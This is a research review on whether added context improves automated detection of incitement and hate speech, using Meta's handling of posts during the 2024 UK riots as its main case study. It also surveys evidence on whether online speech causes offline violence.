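In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write a background explanation for each of 21,480 tweets, many of them from hate groups. They then gave a smaller classifier each tweet along with its explanation. F1 for distinguishing hateful from harmless tweets rose from .72 to .75, and F1 on the dataset's label for incitement to violence rose from .53 to .55. This second, small gain is the only result here that measures the effect of added context on incitement specifically. Like the GermEval labels, the incitement label concerns only what a tweet expresses.

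Model-written background cannot refute the identical-words argument. Gemini's only input was the tweet, so it had no more information than a text-only classifier about the situation in which the tweet appeared.

In *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*, Hossain, Roy and Das (2025) asked models to identify hate speech in 1,000 comments from five regions, translated into English, and to guess the region without being told it. They counted correct guesses only among the comments that each model had correctly identified as hate speech. The best rate was 37 out of 94, and the worst was 37 out of 353, about half of what random guessing among five equally common regions would achieve. Location seems relevant to judging risk, but the study did not compare judgments made with and without it, so it cannot show whether knowing the location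 improves them.

### Why the gains differ so much

Few labels depend on the surrounding conversation, which limits how much a classifier can gain from context on average. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels made without context would match 94.7 per cent of the labels made with context, so perfect use of the previous comment could raise agreement by only 5.3 percentage points.

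But the posts that depend on context make up a large share of the toxic ones. Of the 250 Wikipedia comments, 11 were toxic without context and 16 with it, and only seven were toxic both times. A classifier that copied the first set of labels would match the second set on 94.8 per cent of comments, but its precision would be 7 out of 11 and its recall 7 out of 16, for an F1 of only .52. The same calculation for the 8,018 tweets gives .53. Some of these label changes are noise, as the review of the 1,070 tweets showed, so the true effect of context is smaller than the F1 scores suggest, but an average over all posts still hides most of it.

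The labels matter as much as the number of posts. If annotators never saw the context, a classifier that uses it correctly can score lower. An annotator who saw only the text of the invented post about meeting at the old mill at eight might label it harmless, since it mentions no violence. A model that was also given the broken windows and the rumour might label it incitement, and its better-informed answer would count as an error. In the Balkan study, by contrast, the annotators had seen the videos before labelling the comments. Their labels reflected the same information that the descriptions gave the models, which is probably one reason the gains were larger.

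Much added text is also irrelevant or distracting. In the experiment with model-written background, an earlier method that adds Wikipedia entries for names in a tweet lowered F1 from .72 to .70. For a tweet about Donald Trump, it retrieved an explanation of trump cards. Accurate background can also cause errors. Gemini's explanations averaged 78 tokens (words or parts of words), against 17 for the tweets, and their neutral tone could obscure a tweet's hostility. With the background added, the classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had previously caught, including one calling for all Christians to be killed. It also wrongly flagged 187 harmless tweets that it had previously cleared, although it corrected enough other errors to do better overall.

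People also have trouble with long context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators more of the thread, the annotators tended to ignore all of it, so the researchers showed only the previous comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one under review.

One remedy is to supply context only where it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a version of BERT to predict, from a post alone, whether seeing the previous comment would change the post's label, and it reached a ROC AUC of about 80 per cent. A moderation system could use such a predictor to decide when to fetch the thread. A similar predictor for incitement might pick out phrases like "get them out", whose danger varies greatly between situations, but training it would require judgments of the same posts in different situations, which somebody would first have to collect.

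### An unflattering portrait of the speaker

Relevant context can also mislead a model by putting someone in a bad light. Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Words Like Knives*, using conversations between friends, relatives and partners. GPT-4 wrote the conversations and two backstories for each, one making a character look sympathetic and the other making the same character look blameworthy. For example, a mother who tells her daughter to spend more time at home may be grieving in one backstory and controlling in the other. The study concerns hurtful talk, not physical violence, although the researchers call such talk "violent communication", a term from a school of conflict resolution.

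Human raters judged 120 of the conversations, each with one of the two backstories. They rated the character's overall communication about half a standard deviation more problematic with the negative backstory, although the words were identical. Three language models then rated single lines on the same four-point scale. Their input was the line alone, the line with the conversation, or the line with both the conversation and the backstory.

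The conversation helped all three models match the human ratings, but the negative backstory helped only GPT-4o, raising its F1 from .43 to .46. Llama 4's F1 fell from .53 to .37, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from .45 to .37. Shen and colleagues suggest that the weaker models may have treated the backstory as an excuse for hurtful remarks. The average ratings they report are evidence against this, because with the negative backstory Llama 4 rated lines as more problematic than the human raters did by 0.25 points, and Gemini by 0.10.

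Llama 4 was also too harsh with the positive portrait, by 0.11 points, so the negative portrait does not explain all of its excess harshness. Gemini was too lenient with the positive portrait, by 0.04 points. Llama 4's and Gemini's ratings each shifted 0.14 points more between the two portraits than the human ratings did. GPT-4o's average with the negative portrait did not differ significantly from the human average, so the overreaction is not inevitable.

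A classifier can reasonably give some weight to a speaker's past when assessing incitement, because the speaker's standing and intent are Rabat factors. The experiment suggests that an unflattering detail can affect some models' judgments more than it affects people's. It cannot show how much the detail should affect them, because the human ratings were impressions of invented characters, and the raters may have overreacted themselves.

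### Court cases that come with the facts

Judges at the European Court of Human Rights learn about the situation from evidence the parties give them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the Court's statement of the facts in each case, which averaged about 5,000 words. They asked the model whether the state had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The model's answer matched the Court's in 77 or 82 per cent of the 22 cases scored, depending on the prompt. Answering "violation" every time would have matched in 77 per cent, one case fewer than the better prompt.

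The model had plenty of relevant facts and cited most of those the Court relied on (between 81 and 86 per cent of the available factual paragraphs). It never cited a paragraph that did not exist. It did worse at weighing the facts. Law students who compared its reasoning with the Court's found it weakest at the last step, deciding whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society. That step is the most like a risk judgment, because it involves weighing the danger the state feared against the harm of restricting speech.

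This result gives only limited reason to doubt the missing-facts view. Every prompt included the facts and only the legal guidance varied, so the experiment cannot show how much the facts helped. With 22 cases, it also could not have detected a moderate improvement over always answering "violation". Raina and colleagues report results for Article 10 as a whole, without separate figures for incitement, and the case they discuss at most length, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, concerns printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court wrote the statements of facts after hearing both sides, so they are tidier than anything a moderator would have.

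### What the experiments have varied

The table sorts the results by the type of context supplied.

| Type of context | Study | Addition | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Previous comment | No significant gain |
| Conversational | Menini and colleagues | Preceding tweets | No gain, but the labels changed too |
| Conversational | Xenos and colleagues | Previous comment | Clear gain only on posts that depend on context |
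| Conversational | Anuchitanukul and colleagues | Thread | F1 up .12 on posts that need context, .01 on all posts in the same dataset |
| Conversational | Pérez and colleagues | Article titles, earlier comments | F1 up 2 points for hateful or not, 6 for categories |
| Conversational | Dencker and colleagues | Parent post | Average F1 up 0.4 points, hate speech unchanged |
| Conversational | Alharthi and colleagues | Words of the parent tweet | F1 down for three classifiers, unchanged for one |
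| Conversational | Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic | Video description | F1 up by .07 to .105 |
| Background knowledge | *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* | Model-written explanation | F1 up .03, incitement label up .02 |
| Speaker's past | Shen and colleagues | Negative backstory | Better for one model, worse for two |
| Target's account | Alharthi and colleagues | Follower count and other details | Little or no gain |
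| Location | Hossain and colleagues | None; models guessed the region | Not tested |
| Facts of a legal case | Raina and colleagues | Facts in every prompt | Not tested |

None of these experiments kept a post the same while changing the size of its audience, how far it spread or the level of local tension, and none asked a model how likely violence was or how soon it would come. The backstory study has the closest design, because it keeps the words fixed and changes what the model knows about the speaker, but it concerns how hurtful a remark is to one listener. Shen and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that the social situation can completely reverse how people interpret a statement. That work concerns offensiveness, which, like hurtfulness, is a matter of what a statement means.

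Alharthi and colleagues describe a study that did use data on reach. It classified more than 200,000 tweets about the 2017 London Bridge attack using metadata, including each tweet's retweet count, and reached an F1 of .92. But the classifier used the retweet counts only to decide whether a tweet was hate speech. A high count could help with that simply because hateful tweets spread widely after the attack, whether or not anyone who saw them was ready to act.

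## Crisis designations by people, and the 2024 UK riots

Another way to deal with readiness to act is to have people judge it instead of the classifier. They decide when a place has become dangerous, and the classifier applies stricter content rules there until they decide the danger has passed.

Suppose a classifier scores each post from 0 to 1 for how clearly it calls for violence. A company might normally remove posts scoring above .9 but lower the threshold to .6 wherever crowds are attacking homes. A post that scores .7 would stay up in an ordinary week and come down during riots. The identical-words argument does not count against this arrangement, because the classifier only measures content. The people who choose where to lower the threshold estimate the risk, so the results depend on how quickly and well they choose.

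### Meta's two designations

Meta has the best-documented system of this kind. According to its public description, *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023), the company created the protocol after a recommendation from the Oversight Board and announced it in August 2022. More than 50 outside experts advised on it. The description is only a few paragraphs long and does not list the conditions that activate the protocol.

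Meta's staff begin with events offline, according to the company's human rights report for 2024 (Meta (2025)). Once they designate a crisis, they look for related risks on Meta's platforms and choose measures to address them. They may give reviewers extra guidance, for example not to penalise people who share graphic images to draw attention to a conflict. They may also change the product, for example so that only friends and family can comment on a post, or move staff to a particular problem.

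A Temporary High-Risk Location is a narrower tool that lets Meta restrict specific kinds of potentially violent content in a place for a limited time, and sometimes search for violations before any user reports them. In the UK in 2024, Meta used it to remove calls to bring weapons to any location in the country and calls to force entry into high-risk locations.

The two processes are separate but share some signals, and a place can become a high-risk location without a crisis designation. Meta (2024) lists public reports, trends in content, human rights assessments, the work of its intelligence teams and advice from trusted partners, which are outside organisations that alert it to harmful posts. During elections, staff also watch for changes in what classifiers flag. A classifier's output can therefore help persuade people that a place is dangerous, so the work is not fully divided between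 people and classifiers. But a jump in flagged posts might only mean that more people are arguing about the news.

Meta used both tools in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to its human rights report for 2025 (Meta, 2026). Staff had followed the conflict in the country's east since late 2021 and were already applying the high-risk-location policy when the fighting intensified in 2025. Trusted partners then warned of a growing risk of violence between communities, and Meta designated a crisis under the protocol.

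Designations have mattered more since January 2025, when Meta focused its automated systems on illegal content and the most severe violations. For less severe violations, it now generally waits for a user's report. In a crisis it may search for hateful conduct again, as it did in Libya after it activated the protocol. If staff designate a place late, some hateful posts that software would once have looked for may stay up until a user reports them.

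### From the Southport attack to the designation

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) is the fullest public account of how the system worked in a sudden crisis. The Board reviewed three Facebook posts from the riots that followed the Southport killings.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July | An attacker kills three girls and injures ten other people at a dance workshop; false claims spread that the attacker is a Muslim asylum seeker |
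| 30 July | Police dispute the claims at noon; riots begin, and a group attacks a mosque with bricks and petrol bombs, sets fire to a police car and injures eight officers |
| 31 July | One user calls for people to smash mosques; another shares an image of Muslim men chasing a toddler |
| 1 August | A court lifts the attacker's anonymity in an effort to calm the disorder |
| 4 August | A user shares an image announcing a gathering in Newcastle on 10 August |
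| 6 August | Meta designates the whole UK as a Temporary High-Risk Location |
| 7 August | The riots end, after protests in 28 cities and towns |
| 20 August | The designation ends |

The designation lasted 15 days, counting the first and last, but only two of those days fell during the riots. All three posts were already on Facebook when the designation began. Meta told the Board that it had activated the Crisis Policy Protocol in August but did not give the day.

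Meta had already taken some steps by then. In a February 2025 letter to two British ministers, Meta (2025) said that it had quickly formed a working group on the stabbings, with members from its policy, operations and law enforcement teams who were in touch with the police. A spokesperson later said that Meta had responded "immediately", according to a news report archived as News Sniffer's *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*. Fact-checkers rated several posts that misnamed the attacker as false, and Meta reduced their visibility within hours. It did not open a crisis centre like the one it had set up for Ethiopia in 2021.

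Meta's staff therefore probably knew about the violence for days before they designated the country. The delay came from the decision, or the process leading to it.

### Three posts that software left up

Users reported all three posts as hate speech or violence. Meta's automated tools found no violation, and automated systems upheld that result when the users appealed. Nobody at Meta looked at the posts until the Board selected them. By the time the Board announced the cases on 3 December 2024, about four months after the riots, Meta had reversed one decision and confirmed the other two.

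| Post | Date and views | Automated result | Meta's later human view | Board's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque post: text urging people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" live | 31 July; over 1,000 | Left up twice | Remove, because it advocates violence against places that could kill or seriously injure people | Breaks the rule on violence and incitement |
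| Newcastle image: a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chases smaller Muslim men, with a time and place to gather, the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough" and the caption "Here we go again" | 4 August; under 1,000 | Left up twice | Keep, because it contains no threat or target | Breaks the rule on violence and incitement |
| Toddler image: four Muslim men, one with a knife, chase a crying toddler past Parliament as a plane flies towards Big Ben, with the caption "Wake up" | 31 July; over 1,000 | Left up twice | Keep, because it refers to the man or men falsely accused of the stabbings | Breaks the rule on hateful conduct by presenting Muslims as violent criminals |

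Both images were probably AI-generated. The Board overturned all three of the original decisions on 23 April 2025.

The mosque post named the targets and the acts and would have broken Meta's rules at any time, so a classifier needed no information about the riots to catch it. Digital Speech Lab's *Public Comment for Oversight Board case on Posts Supporting UK Riots* said that it did not seem to be a borderline case and urged the Board to find out why the software missed it. The Board did not give a reason. The software may have missed the post because it threatens buildings. Meta's public rule referred to threats against people, and only its internal guidance explained that attacks on places could count too, so its classifiers may have learned mostly from threats against people. Whatever the cause, the classifiers failed to recognise content, which is the task they should be best at.

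The Newcastle image is much harder to judge from its content alone. "Enough is enough" is an ordinary political slogan, and "Here we go again" could just express weariness. The Board relied on facts from outside the post. People had used the hashtag to organise earlier riots, and crowds had already attacked a hotel housing asylum seekers and burned a library. Given those facts, the Board took the picture of a man chasing Muslims to show what people were supposed to do in Newcastle.

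Meta already had a rule that could account for such facts. It bans coded threats when a post has both a threat signal, such as a call to join in violence, and a contextual signal. The Digital Speech Lab points out that one contextual signal is "local context or expertise" confirming that the statement could lead to imminent violence. The researchers thought the riots met this condition, but added that a similar post in other contexts often would not.

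In practice, someone has to pass the post to a person who can apply such a rule. Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) explains that specialist teams are trained to apply "context-only policies" to content that reviewers escalate. Software cleared the Newcastle image twice without escalating it, so the specialists never received it. Relying on people to assess the situation has this general weakness when a classifier also decides which posts they see, because its mistakes about content can keep them from ever considering the relevant facts.

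### When the people who knew the facts disagreed

Meta defended the two images even after people had reviewed them, and a lack of information cannot explain why. By December 2024, its staff knew how the riots had begun, spread and ended, which is more than any model or moderator could have known on 4 August.

Meta used context as a reason to keep the toddler image up. Its rules at the time banned claims that a whole group was criminal but allowed statements about the actions of particular members, and Meta took the image to be about the man or men in the false rumour about the Southport attacker. The Board knew about the same rumour but drew the opposite conclusion, because the image showed four men instead of one, a boy instead of three girls, and London instead of Southport. It also thought it strange to excuse hate speech by pointing to disinformation that anti-Muslim prejudice had largely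 fuelled.

The Board attributed the decisions to reviewers, and perhaps even Meta's policy staff, following a checklist written mainly for text. If no single element of an image contained an explicit threat or an explicit claim about all Muslims, they found no violation. A model given the same checklist and a perfect description of the riots might well have made the same decisions.

The disagreement is weaker evidence about people's ability to estimate danger, because Meta's argument about the Newcastle image concerned what the rule should cover. Meta argued that a post needs a threat or a clear target to break the rule, even during widespread disorder, because the company wants to protect political speech around protests. The Board did not report that anyone at Meta had thought violence unlikely.

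### How the Board reached "significant"

The Board found that the posts broke Meta's rules, then used the six Rabat factors to check whether removing them was consistent with freedom of expression. On context, it cited the escalating attacks and the false claims that influential accounts had amplified. On content, it found that people would understand all three posts as encouragement to join the riots, either directly or through dehumanising language. It considered speaker, intent and extent together, and only briefly. It wrote that during severe disorder even a person with little influence could post something that went viral and did great harm. The toddler image also carried the logo of a prominent anti-immigrant account.

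On likelihood and imminence, the Oversight Board concluded that the chance of "a single hateful post" inciting more unrest and violence was "significant". It reasoned that riots were under way and that each post called for or encouraged violence. It did not quantify the chance, compare the posts with similar ones or estimate how many readers lived near a mosque.

The posts' small audiences make this hard to translate into a probability. If each view has an independent chance of leading to an attack, about 1 viewer in 9,500 would have to act for a post with 1,000 views to have a 10 per cent chance of causing one. That rate seems high for people scrolling through Facebook, even in that week. The Board could answer that nobody knew on 31 July how far the posts would spread, and that one false post about the attacker was shared more than six million times. Its reasoning would then depend on how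 far a post might have spread rather than how far it did, which is a sensible basis for a quick decision.

The phrase "a single hateful post" is also ambiguous. The Board may have meant that each of these posts was likely to cause violence, or that at least one of the many in circulation was likely to. If 1,000 similar posts each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, although any particular post almost certainly will not. A company that sets rules for millions of posts has good reason to care about the larger figure, but a court applying the Rabat test to one speaker would need the smaller one.

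The premise about content is weakest for the toddler image. The Board wrote that each post "directly calls for or encourages violence", but it had found that this image broke the rule on hateful conduct, not the one on incitement. The image presents Muslims as a threat to children, which is a common way to justify violence, but its only call to action is "wake up".

A former Meta employee who had supported the Board's work criticised this ruling and several others in an article for the Cato Institute, arguing that the Board often limits speech because of "strained views of harm" and uncharitable readings. The article's detailed objections concern other cases, mainly posts about immigration in Poland and Germany. They have little force against the mosque post, which even a charitable reading could not excuse, but more against the toddler image, whose connection to violence depends on what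 viewers might come to believe about Muslims.

### A gathering announced six days ahead

The user shared the Newcastle image on 4 August, and the gathering was due on 10 August. The Board called the risk "likely and imminent" without discussing the six-day gap.

Under *Brandenburg*, the six-day gap would probably be a serious obstacle. The date is definite, unlike the "indefinite future time" in *Hess*, but the police would have most of a week to prepare and people would have time to change their minds. The Rabat test sets no time limit, and the definition it borrows requires only an imminent risk. This fits the facts better, because crowds were already attacking people and buildings on 4 August, and someone stirred by the image could act without waiting until the 10th or travelling to Newcastle. The Board's reference to "additional unrest" covers violence on any of those days.

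The riots ended on 7 August, three days before the announced date. This is weak evidence about the risk on the day of posting, but it shows how much can change in six days. It also helps explain why courts that may imprison a speaker want the danger to be imminent.

A company that only removes a post can reasonably act earlier than a criminal court would. If it waits until the evening of the gathering, most of the people who will go will already have seen the announcement. It could also limit the post's distribution at first and review it again as the date approaches. The Board rejected milder measures as insufficient for all three posts. It did not consider the Newcastle image separately on this point, although that was the only post with a future date.

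Any current language model can easily read the two dates and work out that they are six days apart, but a person has to decide whether six days is soon enough to count as imminent.

### Late decisions and wide boundaries

The Board thought crisis measures would have worked best in the hours and days after the attack, when the false claims were spreading fastest. The petrol bombs at the mosque on 30 July would have been an obvious trigger. If Meta had designated the UK a crisis that night, all three posts would have appeared while the designation was in force.

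Yet the temporary rules that Meta disclosed would not clearly have caught any of the posts, because none of them told people to bring weapons or force their way into a building. The mosque post already broke an ordinary rule, and the Newcastle image asked people only to gather. An earlier designation would have helped mainly if it had brought other measures that the Board names, such as searching for particular keywords and hashtags, assigning regional specialists, and telling ordinary reviewers how to interpret slogans and images connected with the riots. A search for "EnoughIsEnough" would have found the Newcastle image, and a reviewer who knew how rioters were using the hashtag might have removed the image.

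The same search would also have found posts that used the hashtag to complain peacefully about immigration or quoted it to condemn the riots. Stricter rules do the most harm during protests, because more people have something political to say then. In 2025 Meta activated the protocol for youth-led demonstrations in Madagascar, Nepal and Serbia, among other places. Meta says it did this to deal with content that broke its rules, but it does not report how many lawful posts about the protests its systems removed by mistake.

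Meta also drew a wide boundary, designating the whole country when the protests affected 28 cities and towns. In the earlier worked example, a sentence appeared 950 times in calm places and 50 times amid riots. Suppose that 450 of the calm appearances were in quiet towns in the same country as the riots. If people designate only the rioting towns, the designation covers exactly the 50 dangerous posts. If they designate the whole country, it covers 500 posts with an average risk of about 1 in 1,000. That average is only twice the text-only score. It is a tenth of the true risk amid the riots and about 100 times the true risk in the quiet towns.

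A narrow boundary can miss dangerous posts. The riots reached new towns within days, so a list of dangerous places would often have been a day out of date. Someone in a quiet town can also invite people to Newcastle. A national designation was defensible for the specific rule about bringing weapons, which interferes with very little legitimate speech, but it would be much harder to defend for a rule that lowered the threshold for every angry post about immigration.

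Which places Meta designates depends on who can get its attention. In the UK, Meta was in touch with the police and sent updates to the Home Office, the technology department and Ofcom, the communications regulator. In Congo, it relied on trusted partners. A region with few partners, no active regulator and a communications blackout, as in Tigray, could become dangerous well before Meta's staff had enough reports to designate it. A government facing mass protests may also welcome stricter rules on what protesters can post. Meta's yearly reports name only some of the places where it used the protocol, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats similar situations alike.

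### Meta's reply to the recommendations

Meta had to remove the two images, but the Board's five recommendations were not binding. The most important one for speed was to identify core criteria that, when met, would immediately activate the protocol. At the time, Meta had a list of conditions that could lead to activation but did not guarantee it.

In June 2025 Meta said it was assessing the idea. In its report on the second half of 2025, it declined to add such criteria and marked the recommendation as needing no further action. It argued that the protocol already balances speed against consistency and must stay flexible as conditions change. Automatic triggers would produce some false alarms, but a company could limit the damage by making the first designation provisional, for example for 48 hours, and letting staff cancel it. Meta did not address this option in its reply.

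The Board also asked Meta to send possible incitement to in-house reviewers during a crisis and have them write guidance for everyone else. Meta is doing part of this. It has finished internal instructions for ordinary reviewers to escalate certain content, including images, that could lead to imminent violence, and it planned to share documents about the process with the Board confidentially. Such instructions might have helped with the Newcastle image if a person had been reviewing it, but software alone was making the decisions.

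Meta answered in part that it already had a second procedure, the Crisis Assessment Framework, which it updated in the summer of 2024. Meta says it used the framework during the protests in Türkiye in March 2025 and the conflict between India and Pakistan that May. Before designating a crisis, staff consider how much user reports and complaints from regulators have risen, whether the usual detection tools can follow the trend, and whether normal enforcement is falling behind. These signals mostly measure the strain on Meta's own systems. They may rise after the danger does, because users have to see harmful posts before they can report them.

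Meta has made less progress on the other three recommendations. In June 2025 it said it would consider stating publicly that its rule covers serious threats against places, at least when people are in them. As of its report on the second half of 2025, it was still assessing the other two, which were to develop criteria for recognising accusations of serious crime in images and to compare crowd-written notes with professional fact-checking when false information threatens public safety.

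### Language models and the next crisis

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would move much of its content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the tools are built on large language models, and Meta will rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its human moderators. Meta said it would deploy each system once it consistently outperformed existing methods, and wrote in its integrity report for the first half of 2026 that deployment is beginning.

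Meta expects the new systems to respond faster to real-world events and to adapt to code words and emoji whose meanings vary by region. It does not explain how information about an event would reach them. Meta says people will keep making the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Crisis designations seem to belong in this category, but the announcement does not mention them.

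Moving review from moderators to language models could make crisis rules quicker to apply. When thousands of moderators work for outside companies, someone has to write the guidance, distribute it and check that everyone understands it. A language model can follow a new instruction as soon as it appears in the prompt, as the experiment with the protected status of Trump voters suggested. A note explaining that rioters were using "EnoughIsEnough" to organise attacks could have reached every automated review within minutes on 4 August. But Meta did not designate the UK until 6 August, and faster review does not shorten the time people take to make that decision. A mistaken note would also spread within minutes, and there would be fewer moderators to notice the mistake.

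The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, responded within days. They welcomed the possible gains but wrote that safeguards against bias and invented output must "keep pace with fast-breaking global crises". They asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and said independent oversight was necessary whether people or machines moderate.

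On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into language models in content moderation, intending to produce guidance for the whole industry. Its list of risks includes whether such a system "can be trusted to protect human rights during crisis situations". The Board asks for evidence on how models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how outsiders could test and audit it. The question about passing posts to people is directly relevant to the UK cases, in which nobody at Meta saw the posts until the Board asked about them.

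An auditor could test a model by replaying a past crisis, giving it each post with only the information available at the time. The Newcastle image, for example, would come with a list of the attacks up to 4 August. The auditor would then present the same image as if it had appeared in an ordinary week. If the model gave the same answer both times, it would not be taking the situation into account. The UK riots are a poor choice for this test because the training data of any model trained since then probably includes accounts of them and may include the Board's ruling. A more recent crisis would avoid that problem, but the auditor would still have to decide which answers were correct. Meta's staff and the Board disagreed about two of the three UK posts, so a model could not have matched them both.

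## Whether violence can be predicted from speech, and how to score a prediction

To score a model's answer on the Newcastle image, an auditor would need to know how likely violence was on 4 August 2024, which nobody knows. All four views assume that such a likelihood exists, and they differ mainly on who or what could estimate it. Some researchers have tested part of this assumption by measuring whether speech increased violence in a place. Others have tested whether forecasters can predict where violence will break out.

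### Radio in Rwanda

Before and during the 1994 genocide, the Rwandan radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Villages that could hear it may have differed from other villages in wealth or distance from the capital, so simply comparing the two groups would prove little about the broadcasts' effect. Yanagizawa (2009) instead used differences in reception caused by hills between transmitters and villages. Hills block the signal regardless of villagers' attitudes toward their neighbours, so otherwise similar villages had different reception.

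*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014), the published version of the study, attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the overall violence, to the station. The broadcasts caused more militia violence by drawing in people from nearby villages than by directly influencing villages with reception. Counting only the station's audience would therefore have missed more than half of its effect on militia violence.

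The political scientist Scott Straus had already reached a more sceptical conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He examined the timing and content of the broadcasts and people's exposure to them, interviewed perpetrators, and rejected the common belief that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide. According to The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?*, he thought the station had at worst a "second-order impact", much smaller than that of face-to-face mobilisation by local leaders. The 2019 version of the paper does conclude that broadcasts instigated certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

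Both findings can be true, because if the station accounts for 10 per cent of the violence, other causes account for most of it. Straus also argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, and Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that an average effect cannot disprove this. The hills are also limited evidence, because they show who could hear RTLM but not who listened.

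### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks. They collected 176,153 posts from the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and counted how many each week contained the word "refugee". They estimated each municipality's exposure from the share of its residents who were active on the page.

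When the number of posts about refugees rose, attacks on refugees rose more in places with more AfD page users. Müller and Schwarz compared two cities one standard deviation apart in exposure. The rise in attacks from a week with few refugee posts to a week with about 123 more was larger in the more exposed city, by about 35 per cent of the average attack rate. Posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees.

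Attacks could also cause posts, since people discuss the news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet failed. Outages cut people off from posts but should not otherwise affect how they feel about refugees. During severe local internet outages, attacks were 70 per cent below average, and the link between posts and attacks disappeared.

The 70 per cent figure is very uncertain because only 313 combinations of a municipality and a week had a severe outage. At the average rate, about two attacks would be expected across all of them, so one more or fewer would change the result a lot. Müller and Schwarz tested for coincidence by generating 500 random sets of outages, 97 per cent of which gave a weaker result than the real one. The effect is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but the test does little to establish its size. Müller and Schwarz claim only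 that Facebook helps to spread hatred of refugees that has other sources.

### Tweets in London and Baltimore

Other studies have nothing like a hill or an outage to help separate cause from correlation. *Hate in the Machine* (Williams, Burnap and colleagues, 2019) linked police, census and Twitter data for London over eight months. Areas and periods with more anti-Black and anti-Muslim tweets also had more racially and religiously aggravated crime. According to a summary on OUPblog, the association remained after the researchers accounted for education, age, employment and race. In an area with a 70 per cent black and minority ethnic population and 300 hate tweets a month, the predicted rate of aggravated violence was up to 100 per cent higher. As the summary notes, this does not show that online hate speech directly causes hate crime.

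In *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests* (2018), Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues studied the 2015 Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray in police custody. They used a neural network to find moral language in 18 million tweets. According to USC Today, the number of arrests each hour rose with the number of moralised tweets in the preceding hours. Arrests are an imperfect measure of violence because they also depend on how many officers are present and what orders they have.

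InnovationMap reports 0.25 more arrests for each one-unit increase in moral tweets over four hours. A unit is very unlikely to be one tweet, because if only 1 per cent of the 18 million tweets were moral, a quarter of an arrest for each would come to 45,000 arrests. Mooijman and colleagues write that moralisation alone is not always enough to produce violence.

Research on the 2024 UK riots has mostly described how speech and violence interacted. Munk and Ahmad (2026), in *When lies go viral*, reviewed 40 English-language sources and described a feedback loop in which false claims online sparked violence and people then recirculated the claims to justify it. They did not estimate how much violence the claims caused. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) adds that unrest usually has several long-term and short-term causes. News reports often call the trigger "the cause", although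 it is only one of several.

### From a district to a single post

These studies are fairly good evidence that speech can increase violence, at least where tension is already high, but they don't give the risk from any particular post. In the German data, the AfD page had an average of 84 refugee posts a week, or about 9,300 over the whole period. Dividing the 3,335 incidents by 9,300 gives more than one incident for every three posts, which is absurd as an estimate of the risk per post. The posts were a measure of the national mood, and most of them probably caused no incidents.

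The same average effect can also come from very different sets of posts. Suppose 1,000 hateful posts lead to one extra attack in a town. Each post may have carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, or one post may have persuaded the attacker while the other 999 had no effect. A study that counts posts and attacks by town would give the same result either way. In the first case, a moderator would have to decide whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 justifies removing all the posts, while in the second the moderator would want to remove only one.

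Predictions also get weaker for smaller areas. In the German data, the weekly number of refugee posts accounts for about 34 per cent of the variation in the national weekly number of attacks. The main model of weekly attacks in each municipality accounts for only 4.5 per cent, even though it allows for permanent differences between places and for nationwide changes from week to week. An average municipality had an incident about once every 149 weeks. If its rate rose by 35 per cent, it would have one about every 110 weeks, so about 99 weeks out of 100 would still pass without an incident.

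The predictors are another problem for using such results in moderation. Müller and Schwarz counted posts containing an ordinary word, and Mooijman and colleagues counted moral language, but neither is a sign of incitement. A program trained to predict violence might learn to flag people who say that a death in police custody was wrong.

### Forecasting riots and wars

People with access to intelligence did not foresee the scale of the UK riots. *Police forces were unprepared for far right riots this summer* (Barber, 2024) reports that a police risk assessment from spring 2024 described the far right as somewhat more active but rated violent disorder a "low" risk. The assessment came months before the Southport attack and could not have accounted for it. A later inspection found that police intelligence systems were fragmented and that forces had no cohesive strategy for monitoring community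 tensions, according to a summary by the Cheshire Police and Crime Commissioner (2025).

Language models did poorly in one test on armed conflict. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level, using 660 cases from 22 countries.

| Forecaster | Information | F1 |
|---|---|---|
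| Logistic regression | Eleven facts about recent violence, but not the country | .402 |
| Llama 3.3 | Country and dates | .374 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | .333 |
| Always answering "yes" | None | .333 |
| Llama 3.3 | Country, dates and three monthly event counts | .252 |
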